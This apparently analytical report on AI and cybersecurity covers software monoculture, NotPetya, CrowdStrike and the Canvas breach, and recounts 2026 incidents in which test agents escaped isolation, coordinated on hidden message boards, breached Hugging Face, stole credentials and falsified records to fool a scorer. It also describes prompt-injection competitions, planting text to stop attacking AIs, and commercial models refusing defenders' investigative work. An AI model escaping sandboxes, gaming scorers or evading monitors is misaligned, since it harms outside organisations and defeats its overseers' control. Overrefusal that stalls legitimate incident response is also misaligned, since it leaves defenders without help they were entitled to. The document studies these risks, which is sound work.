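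The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work, and some replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones.

The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. An old counting error would have written past the end of a list, but the Rust program stopped instead. The compiler missed other mistakes. An AI reviewer caught a use-after-free error in one translation, at the boundary with a C library. Another translation put a necessary step inside a debugging check, so the step disappeared from the released program.

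This is Sumner's own account, and Anthropic, which sells the model, owns Bun. There is some outside confirmation that the result works from Willison (2026), who found the Rust version inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on many computers.

At the same price per line, translating a 200,000-line pump-control program would cost about $62,000. But few such programs are likely to have a million checks to show whether the translation behaves like the original, and someone would still have to test it on real pumps.

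AI could also make proofs easier to write. Software can check every step of a proof, so the utility wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. People would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

### Safer software and more incidents

Google and Mozilla are unusually capable developers. For a broader picture, Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, collected measurements from many security companies:

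| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned applications with no flaw on a standard list of ten serious kinds | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) |
| Median time to fix serious flaws found by hired testers | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) |
| Time before victims detect and remove intruders | Over 400 days (2011) | About 12 days |
| Time before attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws | 63 days (2018) | 5 days (2023) |

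Healey and Jain take all four as signs that defenders are gaining, but the last is ambiguous. They think faster patching has forced attackers to hurry, though attackers may have become better at writing exploits. Five days is also much shorter than 37, although the two figures cover different sets of flaws. The application figures come from Veracode, whose customers pay to have their software scanned and probably care more about security than most firms.

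The harm from attacks hasn't fallen. Healey and Jain cite figures showing that companies report about 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, and that the median loss is about 15 times higher. Some of the increase may come from better reporting and from firms doing more business online. The largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. So even if software improves on average, an attacker who will accept any victim can still find many.

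A later article from Aspen Digital reports that the share of applications with known flaws left open for more than a year has risen from 42 to 49 percent. It also cites Veracode's tests of AI-written code, in which models introduced a vulnerability in 45 percent of tasks on average. The reasoning models of late 2025 did so in 30 percent. If AI doubles the amount of new code without making it safer, the program in the earlier table that fixes half its flaws each year would settle at about 800 flaws instead of 400.

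### What safe code can't stop

An attacker with a nurse's password can log in to a hospital's records whatever programming language the software is written in. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that as code improves, attackers will turn to stolen logins, deception and harmful uses of features that work as designed. Data that Healey and Jain cite show the opposite trend recently, with attackers moving since 2021 from stolen logins toward exploiting flaws, and about 25 percent fewer breaches that depended on tricking someone. That trend could reverse if flaws become scarce, especially since AI can imitate a colleague's voice.

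Safe languages also don't prevent faulty logic. A Rust program can be free of memory errors and still let users in without a password. A proof would catch the mistake only if the specification required a password. Suppose a specification requires the pumps to obey every correctly formatted command from the operator's account. If an attacker steals that account, the verified software will carry out the attacker's commands. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a similar problem for drones, in which a correctly formatted but harmful message gets past the HACMS protections.

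In *Vulnerability Finding*, Shostack recommends software designs that assume some flaws will remain. These designs use small components with few privileges, so that one break-in does limited damage. He warns that these designs take longer to put in place than patches.

Old equipment may take the longest to replace. Suppose a utility has ten pump controllers that each last 20 years, and replaces one every two years with a safer model. After a decade, five old ones remain, and an attacker who needs only one way in will have one until the last old controller is replaced. The utility could protect the old controllers sooner by putting a small verified device between them and the network. The device could block malformed messages and commands from unknown senders, but not a harmful command from a stolen account.

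## Failures of widely shared software and AI models

If every water utility put the same verified device in front of its old controllers, one mistake in the device's specification would expose them all. A shared component can let one attack reach many targets in several ways. An attacker may find a flaw in a program and use it against every copy. It may take over the channel the program's maker uses to send updates, so that customers' computers install the attacker's code. Or it may break into a company that runs a service for thousands of customers, without touching the customers' own systems.

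### A warning about Microsoft

In September 2003, seven security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the world depended too heavily on Microsoft's software (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They cited figures that put Windows at 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that a computer attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as the system that handles emergency calls, or if it spreads by itself from one machine to the next in a *cascade*. A country can concentrate its defenses on a few indispensable systems, but that doesn't work against a cascade, which spreads most easily among ordinary users' computers.

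Identical backups offer little protection against a cascade, so Geer and colleagues recommended using several kinds of system, as farmers grow several crops. Geer's 2005 *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* cited simulations in which the danger rose sharply once one platform reached 43 percent of the computers communicating with each other. A market would need at least three platforms to keep each one below that share.

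Critics replied that diversity is expensive. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a defect in one type of aircraft could ground much of the fleet. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) added that a company with two systems has to watch for flaws in both.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that computers with the same software still have different settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that two systems were little better than one, and that one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by less skilled people.

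Which side is right depends partly on how attackers get in. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to give its desktop computers one standard setup. The participants concluded that this would help against attacks on badly configured machines, which they believed were the most common kind, but would amplify attacks on flaws in the software itself. They also expected attackers to move to software flaws once the configuration mistakes were gone. AI that makes such flaws easier to find would probably make that happen sooner.

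### NotPetya

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that displayed a ransom demand but was built to destroy data. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) describes how it spread:

1. It arrived through the update service of M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine.
2. From each infected machine, it used a Windows flaw to reach others on the same network. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March.
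3. Where that didn't work, it collected login details from the infected machine and used them to get into others.

Because of the third step, one unpatched computer could expose a company's patched ones. If a company had patched 4,999 of its 5,000 computers and the last one held an administrator's password, NotPetya could use that password to enter the rest.

Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the malware, and that infections followed in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* puts the worldwide total below 20,000, based on Microsoft's monitoring data. That is almost certainly too low, since the shipping company Maersk alone later reinstalled about 45,000 PCs. The security company Aviatrix repeats a common estimate that the damage exceeded $10 billion.

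Much of the harm from NotPetya fell on companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. A company that avoided M.E.Doc and installed every patch could still suffer because its shipping company was infected.

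Most machines infected by Petya ran Windows 7, according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Windows 10 Immune to Petya, Most Victims Running Windows 7*. Microsoft credits protections built into Windows 10 that make flaws harder to exploit. Microsoft had a commercial reason to say so, and those protections wouldn't necessarily stop someone with a valid password. In a teaching case on Maersk, Columbia SIPA (2022) stresses *network segmentation*, dividing a network into sections so that malware in one can't easily reach the others. A company can do this even if all its computers are identical.

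### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors the computers of many large organizations for intruders. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update made Falcon try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

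CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was worldwide because these computers belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Falcon caused this disruption with a market share far below the 43 percent threshold, so a component's market share is a poor guide to its importance.

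Apple and Linux computers were unaffected because the file was only for Windows. Windows computers that were offline for those 78 minutes or used a different security product were also unaffected. Cautious customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting didn't cover this type of file. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1 percent of customers' computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

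The outage was an accident, but it is good evidence of how far and fast a trusted update channel can reach. In little more than an hour, one file got past the defenses of thousands of organizations because it was an update to those defenses. A misaligned AI that controlled such a channel wouldn't need to attack the organizations one by one.

The outage doesn't show how hard it would be to take over the update channel. CrowdStrike's staff already had permission to send updates, while an attacker would have to steal that permission and stay hidden. The faulty file also held detection settings rather than a new program, so an attacker who could change only such files might be able to crash computers but not control them.

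On the other hand, an attacker would try to do more damage per machine than an accident does. The CrowdStrike losses come to about $600 per crashed computer. Even if NotPetya infected 20 times as many machines as Microsoft counted, its losses come to about $25,000 per machine. The two estimates cover different sets of companies, but a large gap makes sense because NotPetya destroyed data and the CrowdStrike crash mostly didn't. CrowdStrike has adopted staged releases, but an attacker could defeat them by sending out a file that does nothing until every customer has it.

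### The Canvas breach

Schools and universities use Canvas, an online service run by Instructure, for coursework, grades and messages. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure, Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) reports that a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into Canvas on April 29, 2026. Instructure revoked the group's access but found more unauthorized activity on May 7. That day the attackers disrupted the login pages of 330 colleges and universities during exams, and Instructure took Canvas offline.

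The attackers claimed to hold data on 275 million people at nearly 9,000 institutions, according to Krebs on Security (2026). *Canvas Breach May Put 275M Users, 9,000 Schools at Risk* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Instructure had not verified those numbers. The number of institutions seems about right, since Trend Micro's *What Is the Instructure Canvas Breach* counts 8,809 affected customers in 50 countries. The number of people is less certain, and Cleaveland puts the number of users disrupted at 30 million, across more than 8,000 institutions.

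No university could have prevented this by securing its own network. Times Higher Education's *Personalised phishing attacks likely after global Canvas hack* (2026) reported that many universities in Australasia couldn't tell at first whether they were victims. The defense was also centralized. When Instructure shut Canvas down, it cut off the attackers everywhere at once but extended the disruption from 330 institutions to nearly all of its customers.

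An attacker that needed at least 50 institutions, as in the earlier model, could reach thousands through one provider. But the Canvas breach exposed only what Canvas held. The stolen data included names, email addresses and messages, but no passwords or financial records, and the breach didn't give the attackers control of the universities' other computers. An attacker seeking lasting control would need a shared component with more authority, such as security software or a tool for managing computers remotely.

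Human attackers also struggle to use all the access they gain. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) discusses the Russian intrusion into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. This single intrusion gave the hackers a potential way into 18,000 organizations, but they actively entered only about 110. They presumably held back partly to avoid detection, and they may also have had too few skilled staff. An AI with thousands of copies wouldn't have a staff shortage, but entering more networks would still increase its chance of discovery.

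### AI models that fail together

Buying AI from several developers gives a company less diversity than it appears to, because the developers' models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

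The *ExploitGym* results show a similar overlap in security work. Between them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 186 of the flaws, only 29 more than Mythos Preview alone, so a second model may add much less coverage than its own score implies.

An attack that works on one AI model can also work on others. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Many of the attacks were *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in text that an agent reads as part of its work. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. Many worked on models other than the original target, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. A typical attack would transfer less often, because the researchers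 tested only attacks that had already succeeded.

Suppose 6,000 hospitals use the same AI to watch for intruders. An attacker that can also buy access to that AI can experiment in private until it finds text that makes the AI ignore a break-in. The same text might then work at every hospital. The most serious shared weakness would be misalignment. If the attacker and the hospitals' AI were copies of the same model, they might have the same unintended goals.

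Attackers that are copies of one model have a similar problem. Lohn points out that people can manipulate offensive AI agents in much the same ways as defensive ones. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system that plants misleading instructions where an attacking AI will read them. It was over 95 percent effective in their experiments. If planted text stopped one of the 300 agents attacking a water utility, it might stop all of them, and the utility could share the text with other utilities. But the experiments used models from 2024 and attackers that weren't prepared for the trick. A misaligned AI could test its copies against planted text beforehand, or use a mixture of models.

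Lohn suggests that AI developers could reduce shared weaknesses by telling a model to vary its designs and decisions. This takes little effort and could stop one coding pattern from appearing in thousands of programs. It is less likely to help with flaws that the model can't detect, because each varied attempt would still come from the same model.

### Where to put the variety

Suppose the 6,000 hospitals can choose among three AI monitors. For each monitor, there is an independent 1 percent chance that the attacker has found a way to fool it.

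| Arrangement | Attacker can enter at least 50 | More than half | All 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor everywhere | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Each monitor at a third of the hospitals | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| All three monitors at every hospital | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Dividing the hospitals among the monitors makes a total collapse much less likely, but triples the chance that an attacker can enter at least 50 hospitals. This supports Schneier's point that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Using all three monitors at each hospital looks far better, because an attacker has to fool them all. But it costs about three times as much, produces more false alarms, and depends on the monitors having different weaknesses. If an attack that fools one has a 50 percent chance of fooling the other two, the figures in the last row rise to at least 0.5 percent.

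Healey calls attacks like SolarWinds "one-to-multitude" and argues that defenders need an equivalent, in which each dollar or hour of work protects thousands or millions of systems. His examples include Windows Update and end-to-end encryption. This kind of leverage is the strongest argument for uniformity when both sides have equal AI. A defending AI that writes one patch can protect every identical computer, while a defender with five different systems may need five patches, each with its own tests. A single vendor can also watch all its customers for signs of the same attack. But everyone then depends on the update channel, as M.E.Doc's customers did.

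Defenders can get some variety without giving up central updates. In the hospital program with the 16-byte surname field, an attacker has to know where in memory the harmful instructions are. Most operating systems now place code at random locations, so an exploit that works on one computer will often fail on an identical one. If the computers at each of the 6,000 hospitals used one of 256 layouts at random, an attack that tried the same address once at each hospital would work at about 23 of them. At the others, the program would probably crash. Birman and Schneider (2009) conclude in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a uniform system with this kind of automatic variety is a sensible defense. But an attacker that only wants to disable hospitals would still succeed if thousands of them had crashes.

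In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run several versions of a program on the same input and watch for differences in their behavior. The versions can be chosen so that no single input of a given kind can take over all of them. An attacker then can't succeed through a lucky guess, but the method takes extra computing power and doesn't help with a mistake that all the versions share, such as accepting a stolen password.

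For a few essential functions, the best backup may share no software with the main system. The utility's hand-operated valve would still work after a bad update to every pump controller. Lohn warns that AI could lead to the gradual loss of such backups, as organizations install equipment without manual controls and their staff forget how to operate systems by hand.

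## Attacks that crossed institutional boundaries

Attackers can exploit the gaps between organizations as well as the software that connects them. In the town, nobody watches the connection between the water utility and its contractor. Suppose an attacker steals the contractor's password and uses it to reach the pumps. The contractor sees a login at an odd hour, and the utility sees what looks like its usual contractor changing a setting. Each has half of the evidence, and nobody is responsible for combining it. Even if the contractor became suspicious, it would have no authority to shut the pumps down.

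### Five warning signs

Suppose an attack leaves five signs, and an organization has to notice at least three of them to recognize it. The chance that any organization recognizes the attack depends on who can see the signs:

| Where the signs appear | Defenders notice half of what they could see | Defenders notice 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One organization could see all five | 50% | 99% |
| One could see three, another the other two | 12.5% | 73% |
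| Nobody could see more than two | 0% | 0% |

Better AI helps a lot in the first two rows and not at all in the last. The warnings discussed earlier wouldn't help there either, because a victim sends them only after recognizing an attack. The organizations would have to share signs that might mean nothing, as most of them would. Real attacks don't always fit the table this neatly, since a single clear sign is sometimes enough to recognize one.

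### September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners in the United States and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) concluded that the attacks fell into a gap between foreign and domestic intelligence. Agencies that worked abroad were looking for threats to Americans overseas, and domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorist cells inside the country, so nobody was looking for a foreign threat to targets at home.

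The CIA learned in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future 9/11 hijacker, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both lived for a time in San Diego under their own names. The government didn't put either man on its terrorist watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent on a related criminal case then wanted to help find Mihdhar, but colleagues told him that rules separating intelligence from criminal work didn't allow it. The 9/11 Commission found that they had misunderstood the rules and he could have joined the search. An AI that searched the CIA's files might have flagged the two men much sooner, but someone would still have had to send their names to the FBI.

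The attacks also crossed the boundary between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which managed civilian air traffic, and the military's air defenders. Their procedures relied on three assumptions that were all false that morning: that a hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to pass requests through both chains of command, and that the hijackers wouldn't want to crash the plane.

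| Flight | Time of crash | Warning the air defenders had |
|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:46 | Nine minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 9:37 | None that it was hijacked, and a minute or two about an unidentified plane |
| United 93 | 10:03 | None; they learned of the hijacking four minutes after the crash |

FAA headquarters knew that United 93 had been hijacked for almost half an hour before it crashed, but nobody there asked the military for help. Earlier notice might not have been enough. Military officials told the 9/11 Commission that they would have intercepted the plane, but the Commission wasn't convinced.

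Some of the response worked well. After the strike on the Pentagon, the FAA's command center ordered every plane in the country to land, and about 4,500 did so without incident. The FAA could do this quickly because it had authority over all of them. On United 93, passengers learned about the other attacks by phone, outside any official channel, within an hour of the first crash. They fought the hijackers, and the plane crashed about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

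The Commission reviewed the evidence already knowing about the attacks, so the important signs were easier to pick out than they had been in 2001. But its finding that agencies failed to pass on information they already had doesn't depend much on hindsight.

### Two halves of one attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking *ExploitGym*, the test of exploit writing discussed earlier, with some safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without access to the open internet. But they all got software packages from the same internal service, and since May, agents in training had been using it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosures give the following sequence:

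| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to agents under test and let the test continue | |
| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over the package service, repair it, and resume testing | |
| July 8–10 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet | |
| July 11–13 | | Agents break in, and staff cut them off on the 13th |
| July 16 | | The company announces an attack by unknown AI agents |
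| July 17 | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| July 19 | A new alert leads to an investigation | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

On July 17, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, and each had part of the explanation. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. They made the connection three days later, almost by accident. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials revoked, and in doing so learned that both companies were investigating the same attack.

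The delay mattered because the agents were still active. On July 19, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If OpenAI had recognized its agents in Hugging Face's announcement, it might have stopped them before that. Hugging Face had protected itself by cutting off access, but it couldn't shut down agents running on another company's computers.

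There were also gaps between groups inside OpenAI. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert also knew about it, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize its importance. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem when it resumed testing. The agents had a new message board within two days.

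The companies cooperated much faster once they compared evidence. The credentials, the server name and an account at a third company all matched, so by the end of July 20 OpenAI had told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI blocked the test from running the same day. It also worked with JFrog, which makes the package service, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches.

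### Seven hundred agents on one target

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents were doing. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

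The agents shared information far faster than the companies did. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On July 11, one agent reported a way into Hugging Face, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly dropped what they were doing to help. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 7,677 recorded actions that day, about 44 percent of the incident's total.

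This is evidence that AI agents can concentrate on one target within hours without a human directing them, but it is weaker evidence that they needed 700 agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, and the agents sometimes got in one another's way. Their numbers also made them easier to notice. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some clumsy, and soon realized that this was not an ordinary human attacker.

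Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They weren't trying to take control of anything beyond their test. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had reached each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, although Hugging Face had thought they wanted the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to such tests. Hugging Face could see which files the agents opened, but only OpenAI had records of their reasoning.

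METR had only a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and there was so much of it that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and being too charitable to the agents, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### Defenders whose AI refused to help

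Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that connecting several of these alerts revealed the break-in. But the defenders could have been faster. According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but the alerts weren't given high enough priority. The worst of the attack also happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

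The company then tried to use commercial AI models to work out what the agents had done, but the models blocked much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

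The refusals therefore delayed the investigation, but they don't seem to have affected the initial detection. The town's water utility doesn't have the staff or computers to set up another model during an emergency, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model in advance, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Vetted access of the kind Anthropic now offers might also help, but a hospital would have to apply before an attack.

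### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

A smaller case in Australia involved a much longer delay. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, the agent read some of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Reports differ on how many other government systems it accessed.

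Government documents released on November 23 show that news of the incident spread slowly. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but didn't email the Australian government until September 10. Staff saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email came 84 days after the access, and OpenAI had known about the access for at least 29 of those days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but the incident didn't come up. OpenAI then sent its notice to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. It had used AI to write part of the email, so drafting time is unlikely to explain the delay. The company's strategy chief apologized to parliament in October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response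 to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

The harm seems to have been slight, and the agent had been given an ordinary research task. But the government would have had just as little warning if the agent had found a way to change patients' records.

Other companies' tests have also affected outside systems. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. In Anthropic's case, a Mythos 5 agent published a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. PyPI removed it and, like the FAA when it ordered planes to land, had the authority to act for everyone. But removing the package couldn't undo what it had already done, and the agent used credentials from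 one of the systems to get into a security company.

### An attacker that plans around seams

There is no evidence that the agents in any of these AI incidents chose a target because its defenders were badly coordinated. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought it had information about their test. But the boundaries between institutions still helped the agents, because it took longer before anyone could shut them down.

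An attacker that planned around the boundaries between institutions could do much better. It could keep its activity at each organization too slight to cause alarm, as in the last row of the earlier table. It could route each step through a company with no duty to warn the next, or strike when two agencies were each likely to think the other was in charge. It might also use stolen monitoring credentials to hide. Some of OpenAI's agents did tamper with their own records. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people.

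The September 11 hijackers planned against their defenders. They struck at nearly the same time, and on all four planes they switched off or changed the signal that identifies an aircraft to air traffic controllers. But nothing suggests they knew about the confusion between the CIA and the FBI, which may have helped them more. Even a capable AI could have trouble finding such a gap between organizations from outside, because people inside them often don't know about it. Informal contacts also make these gaps less predictable. An attacker with a perfect list of official procedures on September 11 would not have foreseen the passengers' phone calls.

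The Hugging Face attack is also a poor guide to a determined opponent because of how it ended. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face didn't cut off access until a day later, so the defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. OpenAI could also stop the remaining agents because they ran on its computers. If a misaligned AI had copied itself to machines in several countries, the defenders would need permission from many owners to stop it.

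These cases are also a biased sample, because we know only about attacks that someone detected or disclosed. An attacker that exploited the boundaries between organizations well might leave none of them with enough evidence to realize that anything had happened. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but made only 27 public. No court has tested the claim, but if it is true, the public record covers about a third of those incidents.

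In response, Australia plans to make reporting compulsory. Until now, companies have been free to decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government has accepted all the recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including prompt reporting and a new regulator. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 but hasn't set a reporting deadline. A deadline of three days from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice at least 26 days sooner, but OpenAI would still have taken up to 55 days to discover what its agent had done.

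## Recovery from attacks that got through

Even when institutions share everything they know, some attacks will succeed. Defenders can plan to limit how much stops working and for how long. If a hospital can be running again by the afternoon, an attacker gains much less by getting in.

### Twice the attacks, half the repair time

Engineers describe this with *availability*, the share of time that a system works:

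availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

The time between failures runs from the end of one repair to the next failure. Suppose attackers knock out the hospital's records after every 100 days of normal operation, and staff need ten days to restore them. Availability is 100/110, or 91 percent. If attackers knock them out after every 50 days instead, availability falls to 50/60, or 83 percent. Halving the repair time to five days then brings availability back to 50/55, or 91 percent.

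Availability depends only on the ratio of the time between attacks to the time needed for repairs, so AI that made attacks ten times as frequent and repairs ten times as fast would leave availability unchanged. The hospital also doesn't need to know where the next attack will come from.

This no longer holds if AI can speed up only part of the repair. Suppose staff spend two of the ten days driving between sites and restarting machines by hand. AI cuts the other eight days to 0.8, for a total of 2.8. With attacks after every ten days of operation, availability is only 78 percent.

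The formula also treats one ten-day outage like ten one-day outages. A hospital with three days of generator fuel could get through any number of one-day power cuts if it could refuel between them, but not a ten-day one. The formula describes only one system at a time. If 50 hospitals are each down 10 percent of the time, patients can go elsewhere when the outages fall on different days, but not when they all fall on the same days.

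### Two attacks on Ukraine's grid

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organization SANS and the electricity industry's warning center, E-ISAC, finds that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They took over operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers at substations, hitting all three companies within 30 minutes. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) puts the number of substations at more than 50.

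The attackers also tried to slow the recovery:

- They wiped workstations and servers.
- They overwrote the software in devices that carry commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.
- At one or more companies, they reprogrammed the backup power supply to fail during the outage.
- They flooded a call center with thousands of calls.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. According to LMU's lecture notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), power returned within one to six hours, but the companies needed months to restore their computer systems fully. Even a customer who lost power for six hours would still have had it for 99.93 percent of the year.

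The second attack, just before midnight on December 17, 2016, shut down a transmission substation outside Kyiv. BBC's *Ukraine power cut 'was cyber-attack'* reports that the lost power equaled about a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour. Engineers switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

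| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Three regional companies | One transmission substation |
| Affected | About 225,000 customers | 100,000 to 200,000 people, by an estimate that the University of Plymouth repeats |
| Time without power | One to six hours | About an hour and 15 minutes |

The attackers seem to have planned something much worse in 2016. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes an analysis by Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos, who found that the malware tried to disable relays that protect equipment from excessive current. If it had worked, engineers restoring power might have damaged their own equipment, and the outage could have lasted for months. The attempt failed because of coding errors, which an AI attacker might not make. Slowik cautions that other safeguards might have prevented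 the damage anyway.

A fast, practiced recovery is predictable, so an attacker can set a trap for it. After an attack on a power grid, engineers could check every relay before restoring power, but that would lengthen the outage.

Manual control worked in these cases because crews in Ukraine could still operate breakers by hand. A highly automated grid without that option could stay down much longer.

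Ukraine has since had to recover under repeated attack. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it changed its law to let government agencies store data abroad, and it moved important records to data centers in other countries, where a missile strike on a server room in Kyiv can't destroy them. Power equipment is harder to disperse. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly struck the grid, sometimes hitting sites that crews had already repaired. Repairs have kept the grid working, but many areas have had long periods with power for only part of the day. Cyberattacks rarely destroy equipment on that scale, so their damage is usually quicker to repair.

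### The copy in Lagos

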